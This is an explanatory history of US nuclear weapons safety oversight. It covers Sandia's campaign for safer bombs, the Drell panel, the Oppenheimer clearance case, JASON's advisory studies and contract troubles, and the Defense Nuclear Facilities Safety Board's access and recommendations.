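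Sandia supported the letter with an exhibit of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing, some of them mounted on a board. Donald Cotter, Walske's successor, and General Ernest Graves, the AEC's weapons chief, were reportedly furious. They responded to the letter with a large joint study of the stockpile, which Stevens praises for its quality but counts among the "delaying actions". By 1985 Sandia had given the "burned-board briefing" about 245 times, but only about 800 people from outside the laboratory had heard it.

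The campaign did better with new weapons than with old ones. The strong-link system entered the stockpile in 1977 in a new bomb, but the government did not begin modifying old weapons until 1984. A presidential task group found this delay "distressing" in 1985. Budgets favored building new weapons over refitting old ones, and the prospect of replacements became a reason not to modify the old ones.

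Dissent could succeed without a campaign if a senior official was willing to hear it. The rules for joint safety reviews required the final report to include minority opinions. In a 1970 review of the Polaris submarine missile, the AEC's Richard Shay worried that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the shields around its launch circuits. The other dissenters dropped their objections after the Navy proposed some fixes, but Shay held out. His agency arranged for him to brief Walske, and the Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars. Shay received a raise. Cotter held Walske's post by the time Sandia pressed its case about the older bombs, and he took the burned-board briefing as a challenge to how he managed the stockpile.

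### Off alert in 1990

By the late 1980s the dispute centered on the SRAM-A, a short-range attack missile with a W69 nuclear warhead. B-52s carried these missiles while parked beside runways with their crews ready to take off. A fire during an engine start, like the one at Grand Forks, or another aircraft crashing into a parked bomber could scatter plutonium or, less probably, cause a nuclear explosion.

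In February 1988 Peurifoy invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, the joint body of the Defense and Energy departments that had replaced Cotter's committee, to hear Sandia's concerns. He got no reply. The Under Secretary of Energy agreed in March that the problem was serious but referred Sandia to the official who had not replied. That summer a review for the Department of Energy, led by Gordon Moe, concluded that "attention to safety has waned". Early in 1989 Sandia's president signed another warning, which he had softened and addressed to a lower-ranking official to preserve good relations. It also went unanswered.

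These reviews were less independent of one another than they look. Peurifoy was the technical adviser to Moe's group and had represented Sandia on the staff of the 1985 task group. The warning the reviews repeat therefore partly reflects the views of the same few people, though this does not make their conclusions wrong.

The warning finally got past the officials who had been ignoring it after Senator John Glenn visited Sandia on April 26, 1989, while in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague. After Peurifoy briefed him, Glenn asked whether the new Energy Secretary, James Watkins, had heard the warning, and promised to raise it when he saw Watkins soon afterward. Moe was then asked to brief Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, and insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's superior at Sandia refused to approve the travel money, and the laboratory's new president wanted him at a staff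 meeting that day but eventually relented.

The briefings led to another study. The Defense Department official who wrote its terms required it to estimate specific probabilities, although an Energy Department reviewer had already concluded that the weapon failed the written standards. This requirement could delay a decision indefinitely, since nobody could prove an estimate right or wrong.

*Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1990) reports that officials told a Senate hearing on May 23, 1990, that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut that claim. On May 25, *The Washington Post* reported that the Defense Department had decided to keep the SRAM-A on alert. In early June, Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers while the study continued. By the end of the year, he had permanently banned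 loading them in peacetime.

The technical case had been available since 1974 but was not enough by itself to change the decision. Its advocates kept raising the warning until Glenn heard it, and the hearing and the newspaper story then made further delay embarrassing. The end of the Cold War also made the concession easier. President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert in September 1991, so the publicity may have ended this risk only about fifteen months sooner than it would have ended anyway.

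The artillery shells are a counterexample, because the government modified them quickly once the three-dimensional calculations had exposed the flaw. The three physicists called its response exemplary. New evidence from insiders could persuade officials to act when it showed a specific defect in a weapon. Peurifoy's evidence that old weapons might behave unpredictably was harder to act on and easier to dispute.

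### The Drell panel

In June 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the whole stockpile. Sidney Drell of Stanford led the panel. He belonged to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on secret work. The other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate. They were cleared advisers, but Congress, rather than the program, had chosen them. Watkins promised his department's full cooperation. The panel visited a submarine base and a bomber base but had no time to visit the Army's weapons in the field. It could not order changes. Its public report came out in December 1990, with a classified section on individual weapons.

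The House Armed Services Committee's panel found that only 52 percent of the weapons had the modern electrical safety system and only 25 percent had insensitive explosive. It was concerned that officials had left serious problems unattended for at least a decade. It also criticized the safety review groups because the service that used a weapon chaired the group reviewing it, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. The Energy Department's top weapons post had been vacant or temporarily filled for more than three years.

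The panel recommended "red teams" of people who had not worked on a weapon's design, who would look for dangers and could take disagreements to the two secretaries. It also wanted the program to have to prove that a weapon was safe, instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. The *Columbia* investigators found in 2003 that NASA had made the same mistake with foam strikes.

The panel's hardest finding concerned the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. To save space, the Navy had mounted the warheads around the missile's third-stage rocket motor. The motor's propellant could detonate, and the warheads contained conventional explosive. If someone dropped a missile while loading it into a submarine, the motor might explode and throw fragments into several parts of a warhead at once, a case the one-point standard did not cover.

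The designers had chosen this arrangement in 1983 so that the missile could carry eight warheads to its full range. The panel estimated that using insensitive explosive would have required carrying only seven warheads, giving up perhaps 10 percent of the range, or modestly reducing each warhead's yield. A safer propellant would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent. The Navy could also remove the loading danger by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its tube. The panel asked for an immediate national review but did not say whether the Navy should redesign the missile.

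Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who advised members of Congress on nuclear testing, largely agreed with the panel about the weapons' faults. His agreement matters because the laboratories had a reason to emphasize safety. Von Hippel points out that in 1990 safety became their leading argument against a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. The panel wanted the laboratories to study new designs, such as one that would keep the plutonium apart from the explosive until just before use. Kidder warned that this would take a very large number of tests and might not be worth the cost. But the new electrical systems at the core of Peurifoy's proposal needed no nuclear tests, so the laboratories' interest in testing cannot explain his campaign.

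The government solved many of the problems by retiring the weapons that had them. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged that retirements and other changes had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, and that the weapons the United States planned to keep were fully protected against accidental nuclear explosions. The group campaigns against nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to overstate their safety.

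Other changes came slowly or not at all. Sandia Lab News (2013) reported that a factory in Kansas City had built its 1,000th strong link for the refurbished version of the Trident's other warhead, more than forty years after Sandia designed the first strong links. The Navy kept the W88, and when the government overhauled the warhead in the 2020s, it replaced the explosive with the same conventional type. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and has never fielded a weapon that keeps its plutonium apart from the explosive in the way the panel suggested.

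Stevens wrote his history for wide circulation among weapons specialists, but the Energy Department raised its classification to secret. The National Security Archive requested it in March 2014 and published a censored copy in November 2022, 48 years after Fowler's letter. In it, Stevens advises that the public should accept that the risk of an accidental detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

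## Scientists with clearances: the General Advisory Committee and JASON

The three physicists who reviewed the safety of nuclear weapons in 1990 were unusual in answering to Congress. More often, the government clears outside scientists to advise the secret program itself, and it can revoke their clearances. Two American groups have done this at the highest level. The General Advisory Committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) from 1947, and JASON, a group of academics, has advised the Pentagon and other agencies since 1960. The committee gave its best-known advice in 1949. Less than five years later, its former chairman lost his clearance after a hearing in which that advice was part of the case against him.

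### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the AEC a committee of nine outside experts, appointed by the president, to advise it on scientific and technical matters. Robert Oppenheimer was its first chairman, and its members in 1949 included Enrico Fermi, James Conant and the physicist Isidor Rabi.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Edward Teller, the AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss and others wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The AEC asked the committee for its opinion, and eight of the nine members met in Washington in late October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden and had written that he reluctantly leaned toward going ahead.

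The eight unanimously advised against the crash program, partly for technical reasons. The known design needed tritium, and a reactor that uses a neutron to make an atom of tritium cannot use that neutron to make an atom of plutonium. A plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much, so making each gram of tritium would mean forgoing about 80 grams of plutonium that the country could have put into ordinary atomic bombs. Even so, the committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

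The main objection was moral. Six members wrote that a bomb of unlimited power might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever build it. Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but thought the United States should first ask other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon.

The commissioners agreed with the committee by three votes to two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pressed for the hydrogen bomb, and on January 31, 1950, President Truman announced that work on it would continue. David Lilienthal, who chaired the AEC and opposed the decision, recorded that the final meeting with Truman took seven minutes. The public had learned of the question by accident the previous November, when Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned the new bomb on television. The committee's report stayed secret until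 the 1970s, so the public debated the hydrogen bomb in 1950 without the best-informed case against it.

It is hard to say whether Truman decided wrongly. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited because of its large lead in ordinary atomic bombs. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness. Sakharov's inside knowledge makes his view count heavily against the hope that the Soviet Union would have held back too. But it does not refute York, whose argument allowed for a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

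The committee's technical doubts held up better at first. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that the design Teller favored would need far more tritium than he had assumed, and would probably fail even then. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the work. He later called the new idea so "technically sweet" that nobody could argue with it. He had responded to new evidence, as an adviser should, but his opponents mainly remembered his earlier opposition.

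### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but stayed on as a consultant to the AEC, which kept his clearance active. In November 1953 William Borden, a former director of the Joint Committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, told Oppenheimer of the charges just before Christmas. Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, signed the letter that set them out. Almost all of the charges concerned Communist friends and relatives, most of whom the government had known about when it hired him to run Los Alamos, but the last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

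The hearing began in April 1954 before a three-member board appointed by the AEC. The board's lawyer could read Oppenheimer's classified files, but Oppenheimer's own lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when secret matters came up. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's calls with his lawyers and told the AEC what it heard. Rabi told the board that if the AEC did not want Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop asking for it. Vannevar Bush objected that no board should judge a man's fitness to serve by whether he had expressed strong opinions.

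The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, although all three members thought him loyal and discreet with secrets. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about his future role. The commissioners upheld the decision by four votes to one on June 29, one day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Their majority opinion relied on his associations and on "fundamental defects" in his character, and no longer on his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

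There was a real case against Oppenheimer. In 1943, to protect his friend Haakon Chevalier, he lied to Army security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, and he admitted this at the hearing. An official with no special standing might well have lost a clearance for that. But the government had known the facts for about a decade and had renewed his clearance in 1947, so the lie alone does not explain why it reopened the case in 1953.

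In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and that later evidence had revealed more of the bias in the process.

An adviser who loses a clearance loses access to the evidence as well as the job. Oppenheimer could no longer read the reports that any useful criticism of weapons policy would depend on, and he could not have quoted them in public anyway. The courts offer little help, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the decision belongs mainly to the executive branch. There is a good reason for this rule, since judges are poorly placed to decide who might betray secrets, but it also lets a program exclude a critic without showing that the criticism is wrong.

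The effect on other advisers was probably larger but harder to measure. Many physicists shunned Teller, who had testified that he would feel safer if the country's interests were in other hands. Scientists who kept their clearances had seen that unwelcome advice could be held against them years later.

### How JASON works

JASON began in January 1960, when about twenty physicists, mostly theorists, formed a group to advise the government on military problems. Several had worked on the Manhattan Project or studied under people who had. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of a founding member, took the group's name from the Greek myth. It is not an acronym, as Finkbeiner (2011) explains in *JASON past, present, and future*.

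New members join JASON only at the invitation of its leaders, and they can stay as long as they like unless those leaders ask them to go. In 2002, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which then oversaw the group for the Pentagon, tried to appoint three members itself. By Finkbeiner's account, JASON refused them, saying they did not meet its standards, and gave up DARPA's money, which was nearly half of JASON's budget. Officials higher up in the Pentagon then found the group a new office to work for. She concludes that a government that wants honest advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you".

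The government chooses most of the questions JASON studies. Each summer the members spend about six weeks in La Jolla, California, working on studies for five to ten agencies. The questions have to be specific and technical, and JASON avoids policy. Its leaders can negotiate the wording with an agency or turn a request down, but an agency that expects an unwelcome answer can choose not to ask. The members earn their living elsewhere, mostly as professors. In 2004 JASON paid them $850 a day, perhaps a tenth of what industry would have offered.

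JASON's funding passes through a manager, for many years the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) quotes an official's description of the arrangement. The Pentagon signs a general contract with the manager. That contract pays for no research itself, and any agency that wants a study places an order under it. Agencies such as the Census Bureau or the CIA therefore don't have to negotiate their own contracts, but all of them lose access to JASON if the Pentagon lets the general contract lapse.

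JASON's members need clearances, and the manager handles the paperwork. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), a summary of a Pentagon notice, lists clearances up to the levels that cover intelligence sources and "special access programs", whose existence may be secret. The manager must also maintain a secure facility where members can read and discuss such material. Even for members with the highest clearance, the agency that requested a study decides what they need to know for it, and JASON has no right to inspect a laboratory's files on its own initiative.

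The agency that pays for a JASON study also controls the report. Between half and three-quarters of the studies are classified, according to Finkbeiner. Agencies have also withheld unclassified ones. The Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 study of methods for estimating crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations. Aftergood, who worked for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reported that the refusal was under appeal. In May 2019, FAS reported that DARPA had rejected an appeal for the release of a 2016 study called "Counterspace", citing its deliberations and export controls on arms information.

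JASON is therefore more independent than the other cleared advisers in this history, but mostly in how its members reach their answers. The studies below differ in who wanted the answer and what happened to it.

### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam, 1966

In 1966 the physicists Freeman Dyson, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright and the chemist Robert Gomer studied whether the United States would gain anything by using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They seem to have proposed the study themselves, which was unusual. They later recalled their alarm at hearing that a senior military man had suggested throwing in a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the other side guessing. JASON had no formal right to start a study, but its members could propose one to a willing sponsor.

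They kept to military questions, since they expected officers to dismiss a moral argument. They used war games to estimate what nuclear weapons would achieve against targets such as bridges, airfields, tunnels, supply trails and concentrations of troops. On average, one nuclear weapon would have achieved only as much as about twelve ordinary bombing sorties, because the enemy rarely gathered in large groups. Nuclear weapons could knock trees down across a jungle trail, but people could clear the trees or walk around them. Replacing the bombing campaign against North Vietnam would have taken about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year.

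The answer changed when they considered how the enemy could retaliate. American troops and supplies were concentrated in a few large bases and ports, which made much better nuclear targets than anything in the jungle. If the Soviet Union or China gave the guerrillas even a few weapons, the United States would suffer far more than its enemy. The four concluded that using nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage and could end in disaster.

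The JASON report went to the Pentagon, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision, and its readers may never have been close to ordering a nuclear strike. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, began planning for the possible use of nuclear weapons near the besieged base at Khe Sanh. President Johnson had the planning stopped, but no known document connects his order to the report. Outsiders got a censored copy through the Freedom of Information Act at the end of 2002, about 36 years after the scientists did the work.

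Other JASON members worked that same summer on a study that had far more effect. They judged that the bombing of North Vietnam had done little to reduce the flow of men and supplies to the South, and proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to detect the traffic. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara adopted the idea. The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that newspapers published in 1971, described the group's role, and protesters targeted members at their universities. Cleared advisers can correct a program's false beliefs or supply it with new weapons, and outsiders cannot easily tell which they have been doing.

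### Nuclear tests, 1995

By 1995 the United States had gone three years without a nuclear test, and the Clinton administration was negotiating a worldwide test ban treaty. The Pentagon's leaders wanted the treaty to allow explosions equivalent to up to about 500 tons of TNT. The Department of Energy asked JASON what tests of different sizes would contribute to confidence in the American stockpile.

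Sidney Drell, who had led the 1990 weapons panel, also led this study. The group included four people from the weapons laboratories, among them Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer who had campaigned against the unsafe old bombs. JASON's academics could therefore consult designers who knew where a weapon's margins were thin. The group could also use the records of the country's roughly 1,000 tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types over the previous two decades.

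The answer depended on boosting. Modern weapons hold a little deuterium and tritium gas inside the plutonium core, or pit. When the core starts to fission, the gas fuses and releases a burst of neutrons, which makes the fission much more complete. If boosting fails, the first stage may be too weak to set off the hydrogen bomb's second stage. Tests of about 500 tons of TNT would let engineers see boosting begin, but they would have some value mostly if the country continued them for many years. Tests of a few pounds would reveal much less, because designers would have to change the core so much that it would no longer behave like the one in the stockpile. The group preferred to give the weapons more margin, for instance by renewing the tritium more often, and to inspect them closely for signs of age.

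JASON concluded that the United States could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep without exploding any, and published a summary in early August 1995. On August 11 Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and he signed the test ban treaty in September 1996.

Finkbeiner writes that the study allowed Clinton to sign, but that may give it too much credit. The laboratories' directors also had to accept the ban, and the government promised them a large program of experiments and computing to replace tests. Still, JASON gave Clinton a judgment from people who knew the secret test data and whose budgets did not depend on the answer, which his own officials could not provide. It also made the argument open to challenge. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that the weapons could stay reliable indefinitely without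 tests.

### The lifetime of plutonium pits, 2006 and 2019

Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium in aging weapons. Each plutonium-239 atom that decays emits an alpha particle, which becomes a trapped helium atom, and the recoiling uranium nucleus knocks thousands of plutonium atoms out of place. The half-life is about 24,100 years, so only about 0.14 percent of the plutonium decays in fifty years, but nobody knew exactly how much damage a pit could take before it stopped compressing properly. The United States had closed its only pit factory, near Denver, in 1989. If pits lasted only 45 to 60 years, as some planners had assumed, the country would soon need a new factory.

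The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons program, asked JASON to review the laboratories' estimates of how long pits would last. The laboratories had measured old samples of plutonium and looked for signs of age in the results of past tests. They had also added plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as plutonium-239, to fresh metal so that it would gain decades of damage within a few years. They then used computer models to assess whether an old pit's performance might fall by more than its design allowed. JASON checked both the reasoning and the results, and reported in November 2006 that most types of pit would last at least 100 years and that the laboratories had workable remedies for the rest.

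This weakened the case for a large new factory and for a replacement warhead that the George W. Bush administration wanted. Finkbeiner credits one of JASON's stockpile studies with helping to doom the warhead. The program's cleared advisers had told it, in effect, that it did not need something it was asking Congress to buy.

JASON studied pits again in 2019, at the NNSA's request. The full study was classified, but in a short public letter that November, JASON said the government had not given research on plutonium aging enough priority over the previous decade. It called for a focused research program and urged the government to restore pit production as quickly as possible, in case the plutonium aged badly. The NNSA already planned to make 80 pits a year, so the call to restore production was much more welcome.

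The NNSA had saved JASON's funding earlier that year, which might make a reader suspicious of the group's advice, but there is no sign that this changed it. The letter gave no new estimate of a pit's lifetime, and it criticized the NNSA itself for neglecting research. But the two documents are easy to quote selectively. Opponents of the new factories cite the 100 years, and supporters cite the call for speed. Nobody without a clearance can read the full 2019 study to see how JASON weighed them.

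### The report on artificial intelligence

In January 2017 JASON published a report for the Pentagon on artificial intelligence, including artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's. JASON described deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, as a real advance. But it warned that engineers had no good way to verify that such systems would behave reliably or to explain their failures, which was a serious problem for weapons.

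The report was less prescient about danger from AI itself. JASON wrote that most computer scientists found talk of "existential threats" from AI "at best uninformed", and that such predictions came from a small part of the field. In 2023 several of the most-cited AI researchers signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The report may have described expert opinion accurately in 2017, but that opinion changed within six years. The Pentagon had asked for an assessment of the state of research, and JASON had no standing duty to revise it as the field moved.

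### What sponsors get from the advice

JASON does not track what happens to its studies, so the evidence for its influence is mostly anecdotal. In one case Finkbeiner describes, the Pentagon canceled an Army project for an electromagnetic gun because JASON had found that fitting it into a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs. Sponsors told her they use the group when an agency's own advisers are too polite to say a technology will not work. The members think their most useful role is to check classified science. Outside experts cannot review this work before publication, and small groups of government scientists can pursue it for years without anyone catching a basic mistake. The lithium reaction overlooked before the Bravo test is the sort of error JASON's members have in mind, though nobody can say that such a group would have found it.

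Others doubt that the advice has much influence. A former intelligence official told Defense News in 2019 of coming across one JASON study in more than a decade, and thought its findings "didn't really represent reality". One former official's experience is not strong evidence either way. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, asked who had commissioned the studies and whether policymakers could use them. These are fair questions, but secrecy makes them hard to answer, since a study that saved money or prevented an accident would leave few public traces.

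JASON cannot stop a program, but Congress can make JASON's review a condition of funding. Finkbeiner notes that Congress has occasionally refused to renew a program's funding until JASON has reviewed it, which forces the agency to seek a review even if it does not want one.

### The contract lapses and Congress steps in

In late 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for JASON's next five-year contract. On March 28, 2019, three days before the existing one ran out, it canceled the competition and offered to pay for a single study instead. This became public on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper asked the NNSA's head, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, about it at a hearing. She had found JASON's members knowledgeable and still had studies under way with them.

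The Pentagon's spokeswoman told Defense News that its research office now needed one study instead of several, and that the change made "the most economic sense". This explained why the office wanted less from JASON, but not why it had to close the route every other agency used to hire the group. FAS named Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research, as the official who refused to renew the contract. His office had refused to discuss the decision with Aftergood, who suspected a wider move against independent advice. The Navy had just abolished a research advisory committee that had served it for 73 years. The former intelligence official saw no such wider move. Neither Aftergood nor the former official had much direct evidence of the motive.

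The NNSA announced on April 25 that it would temporarily take over JASON's contract. Its spokesman said it needed three studies, on plutonium aging, the detection of nuclear explosions, and the security of computers that run equipment (Gaulkin, 2019, *A golden reprieve for JASON*). A week later, members of both parties in the House and Senate warned the Pentagon that losing JASON could harm national security. The NNSA awarded a $5 million contract in June and then extended it for up to another year, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*.

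That December, Congress put JASON into law with *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), which directed the defense secretary to "seek to engage" its members continually on subjects including "existential and technologically-amplified threats". The law moved responsibility for the contract to another under secretary and required other agencies to pay the full cost of their own studies. The secretary could still end the arrangement, but only 180 days after notifying the defense committees and sending them a report on the costs, the likely damage and where else the government could find such advice.

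The law slows a cancellation and makes it public, but "seek to" is a weak requirement, and the law guaranteed no money. The Pentagon requested no money for the following year, and FAS reports that the House added $3 million for overhead. In early 2021 MITRE won a new five-year contract as the only bidder.

### The search for a manager in 2026

The new contract's record on HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, shows that the Pentagon extended the deadline for ordering new studies from March 31 to August 27, 2026 (*HQ003421D0010*). By then agencies had used about 98 percent of the contract's $47 million limit. On May 21, 2026, the Pentagon published a call for organizations interested in managing JASON. The notice, HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, gave them two weeks to reply and put the group at about 70 scholars, roughly twice the number Finkbeiner gave in 2011.

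The Pentagon planned to consider only universities and nonprofit research centers with special long-term ties to the government, because JASON's research had to be unbiased. The limit did not rule out MITRE, which runs several such centers. However, a request for expressions of interest comes well before any contract.

JASON could keep working after August 27 because orders placed before that date remained valid, but agencies risked losing the ability to commission new work. The Pentagon had already ordered another year of management from MITRE, from March 1, 2026, to February 28, 2027, for up to $7 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026). Seven years after Congress intervened, JASON's future again depended on whether a Pentagon office completed its paperwork in time. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since extended the old contract again or chosen a new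 manager.

### New boards at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has more control over its own advisory boards because it appoints their members. In late 2020 the first Trump administration replaced members of the Defense Business Board with political allies. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, dismissed hundreds of board members soon after taking office in 2021 and ordered a review of the whole system. In April 2025 the Pentagon again dismissed its boards' members, including those of the Defense Science Board, which had given it technical advice since 1956. Officials said the department needed new thinking. Administrations of both parties have removed advisers in bulk without finding fault with any particular advice.

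On January 29, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board, which had focused on adopting commercial technology. In *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, blamed "indecisive overlapping groups" for delays. The new board started with 18 members under Mitch Nikolich, a former Pentagon research official (Edwards, 2026, *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board*). A second round of appointments brought the total to 33, according to the department.

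The merger may well save time, and the members include people with deep experience of dangerous secret work, such as James Gosler, who spent more than 30 years at Sandia and set up a program there to look for vulnerabilities. But a single board leaves less room for disagreement than two. The dispute at Sandia over old bombs lasted so long partly because the officials who controlled the stockpile also controlled the main channel for sending warnings upward.

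The public will also see less of the new board's work than it saw of the Defense Innovation Board's. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) reports that that board met in public, while the Defense Science Board met in private. The new board's three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May 2026 was closed to the public, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). Closing a meeting is normal when members discuss classified programs, and JASON's meetings are closed too. But the defense secretary can replace any member of the new board whose advice he dislikes. To get rid of a JASON member, he would have to cancel the member's clearance, as Strauss did with Oppenheimer, or give up the whole group and explain himself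 to Congress.

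## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

JASON sees only what its sponsors choose to show it, and the Pentagon can drop the group by letting a contract run out. Congress set up a stronger reviewer for the nuclear weapons plants in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small agency with its own engineers with security clearances and a legal right to see the plants and their records. The Board cannot issue orders, so its history is a test of how much a reviewer can achieve with access and publicity alone. For most of three decades it got nearly all the access it asked for. By late 2026 only one of its five seats was filled, and the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the plants, was deciding for itself what the Board needed to see.

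### Why Congress created the Board

GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), drawing on a Library of Congress study, explains that Cold War urgency had put weapons production ahead of safety. As the Cold War faded, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made legislators doubt that DOE could keep its plants safe without outside scrutiny. The release of Hanford's early records in 1986 also gave people living near the plants reason for doubt.

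Chernobyl raised concern about Hanford's N Reactor, which made plutonium and electricity. Like the Chernobyl reactor, it used graphite to slow neutrons and had no containment dome. DOE asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review its production reactors. The panel reported in 1987 that DOE relied almost entirely on its contractors to find safety problems, largely because they knew far more about the plants than DOE's staff did. It recommended independent oversight from outside the department. DOE shut the N Reactor for repairs in January 1987 and never restarted it.

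GAO suggests that the decision to put the Board outside DOE may have been an admission that in-house reviewers might weigh safety against production, a conflict that had also troubled the AEC. But Congress did not give the Board the power to license the plants. The law describes the Energy Secretary as "operator and regulator" of them, and the Board advises the Secretary in both roles.

### Members, inspectors and access

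The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Board needs a quorum of three to vote. In 2025 it had a staff of about 110, roughly two-thirds of them in technical jobs, to cover about 100 facilities at ten sites. By law, the Board does not oversee the Navy's reactor program, the transport of nuclear weapons and materials, or any facility that does no defense work (Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

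Resident inspectors work at five of the sites: Hanford, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the Pantex Plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. They watch the work, talk to workers and write a weekly report. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) counted 14 inspectors and 249 weekly reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or nearly one report per site per week. Engineers at headquarters write monthly reports on the other five sites. The Board publishes all of these reports on its website, so people near Hanford can now read about a faulty ventilation system soon after an inspector notices it, whereas those who lived there in 1949 waited 36 years to hear about the Green Run.

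The inspectors can do this because the law requires the Secretary to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considers necessary. The Secretary may turn away an individual who lacks a clearance or does not need the access for their duties. Twice a year, the Board must tell Congress about every written request that the Secretary has denied.

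The clause moved most of the decision about who needs to know from DOE, which runs the plants, to the Board. The disputes since 2018 have mainly been about whether DOE can take it back.

### What a recommendation can do

The Board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation to the Secretary. The Board must weigh the risk and the technical and economic feasibility of what it asks for, and publish the recommendation for public comment. The Secretary then has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, though the Board can extend that deadline. If the Secretary accepts, DOE has to write an implementation plan and carry it out within a year, or tell Congress why it cannot. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board can reaffirm or revise the recommendation but cannot enforce it. The Board also cannot license or close a plant, or fine its operator.

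Most of the Board's work is less formal. In the 2024 fiscal year it sent DOE 20 letters about safety problems, and half of them required a report or briefing in reply. One letter concerned the design of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River. The designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and get out before they received any radiation dose. The Board's staff pointed out that this assumption was not made at DOE's other plutonium plants.

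A recommendation about Pantex shows the process working as Congress intended. In February 2019 the Board warned that the plant lacked adequate safeguards against some accidents with very severe consequences, for example if a technician tripped and fell onto a partly dismantled weapon. It also found that managers had not fixed known gaps in the plant's safety analysis. The Secretary accepted the recommendation, and DOE wrote a plan to correct the analysis and the safeguards. DOE then reviewed whether the changes had worked and briefed the Board on the results on December 10, 2024, according to its annual report on the Board. The Board then closed the recommendation, nearly six years after making it. Pantex handled weapons throughout, and the Board had no authority to make it wait for the fixes.

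DOE can accept a recommendation and still not fix the problem. In Recommendation 2020-1, the Board said that DOE's nuclear safety rules were too vague in places to ensure that every site protected people adequately. The Secretary accepted it in 2021. DOE's main commitment was to issue a new order, by December 27, 2024, on the safety analyses that govern how a plant may operate. Experts from DOE, industry and the Board drafted the order together. Lee (2026), the Board's only remaining member, wrote in a report to Congress on January 6, 2026, that DOE had still not issued it. DOE had told the Board in May 2025 that it could not give a date until it better understood the changes under way in the department.

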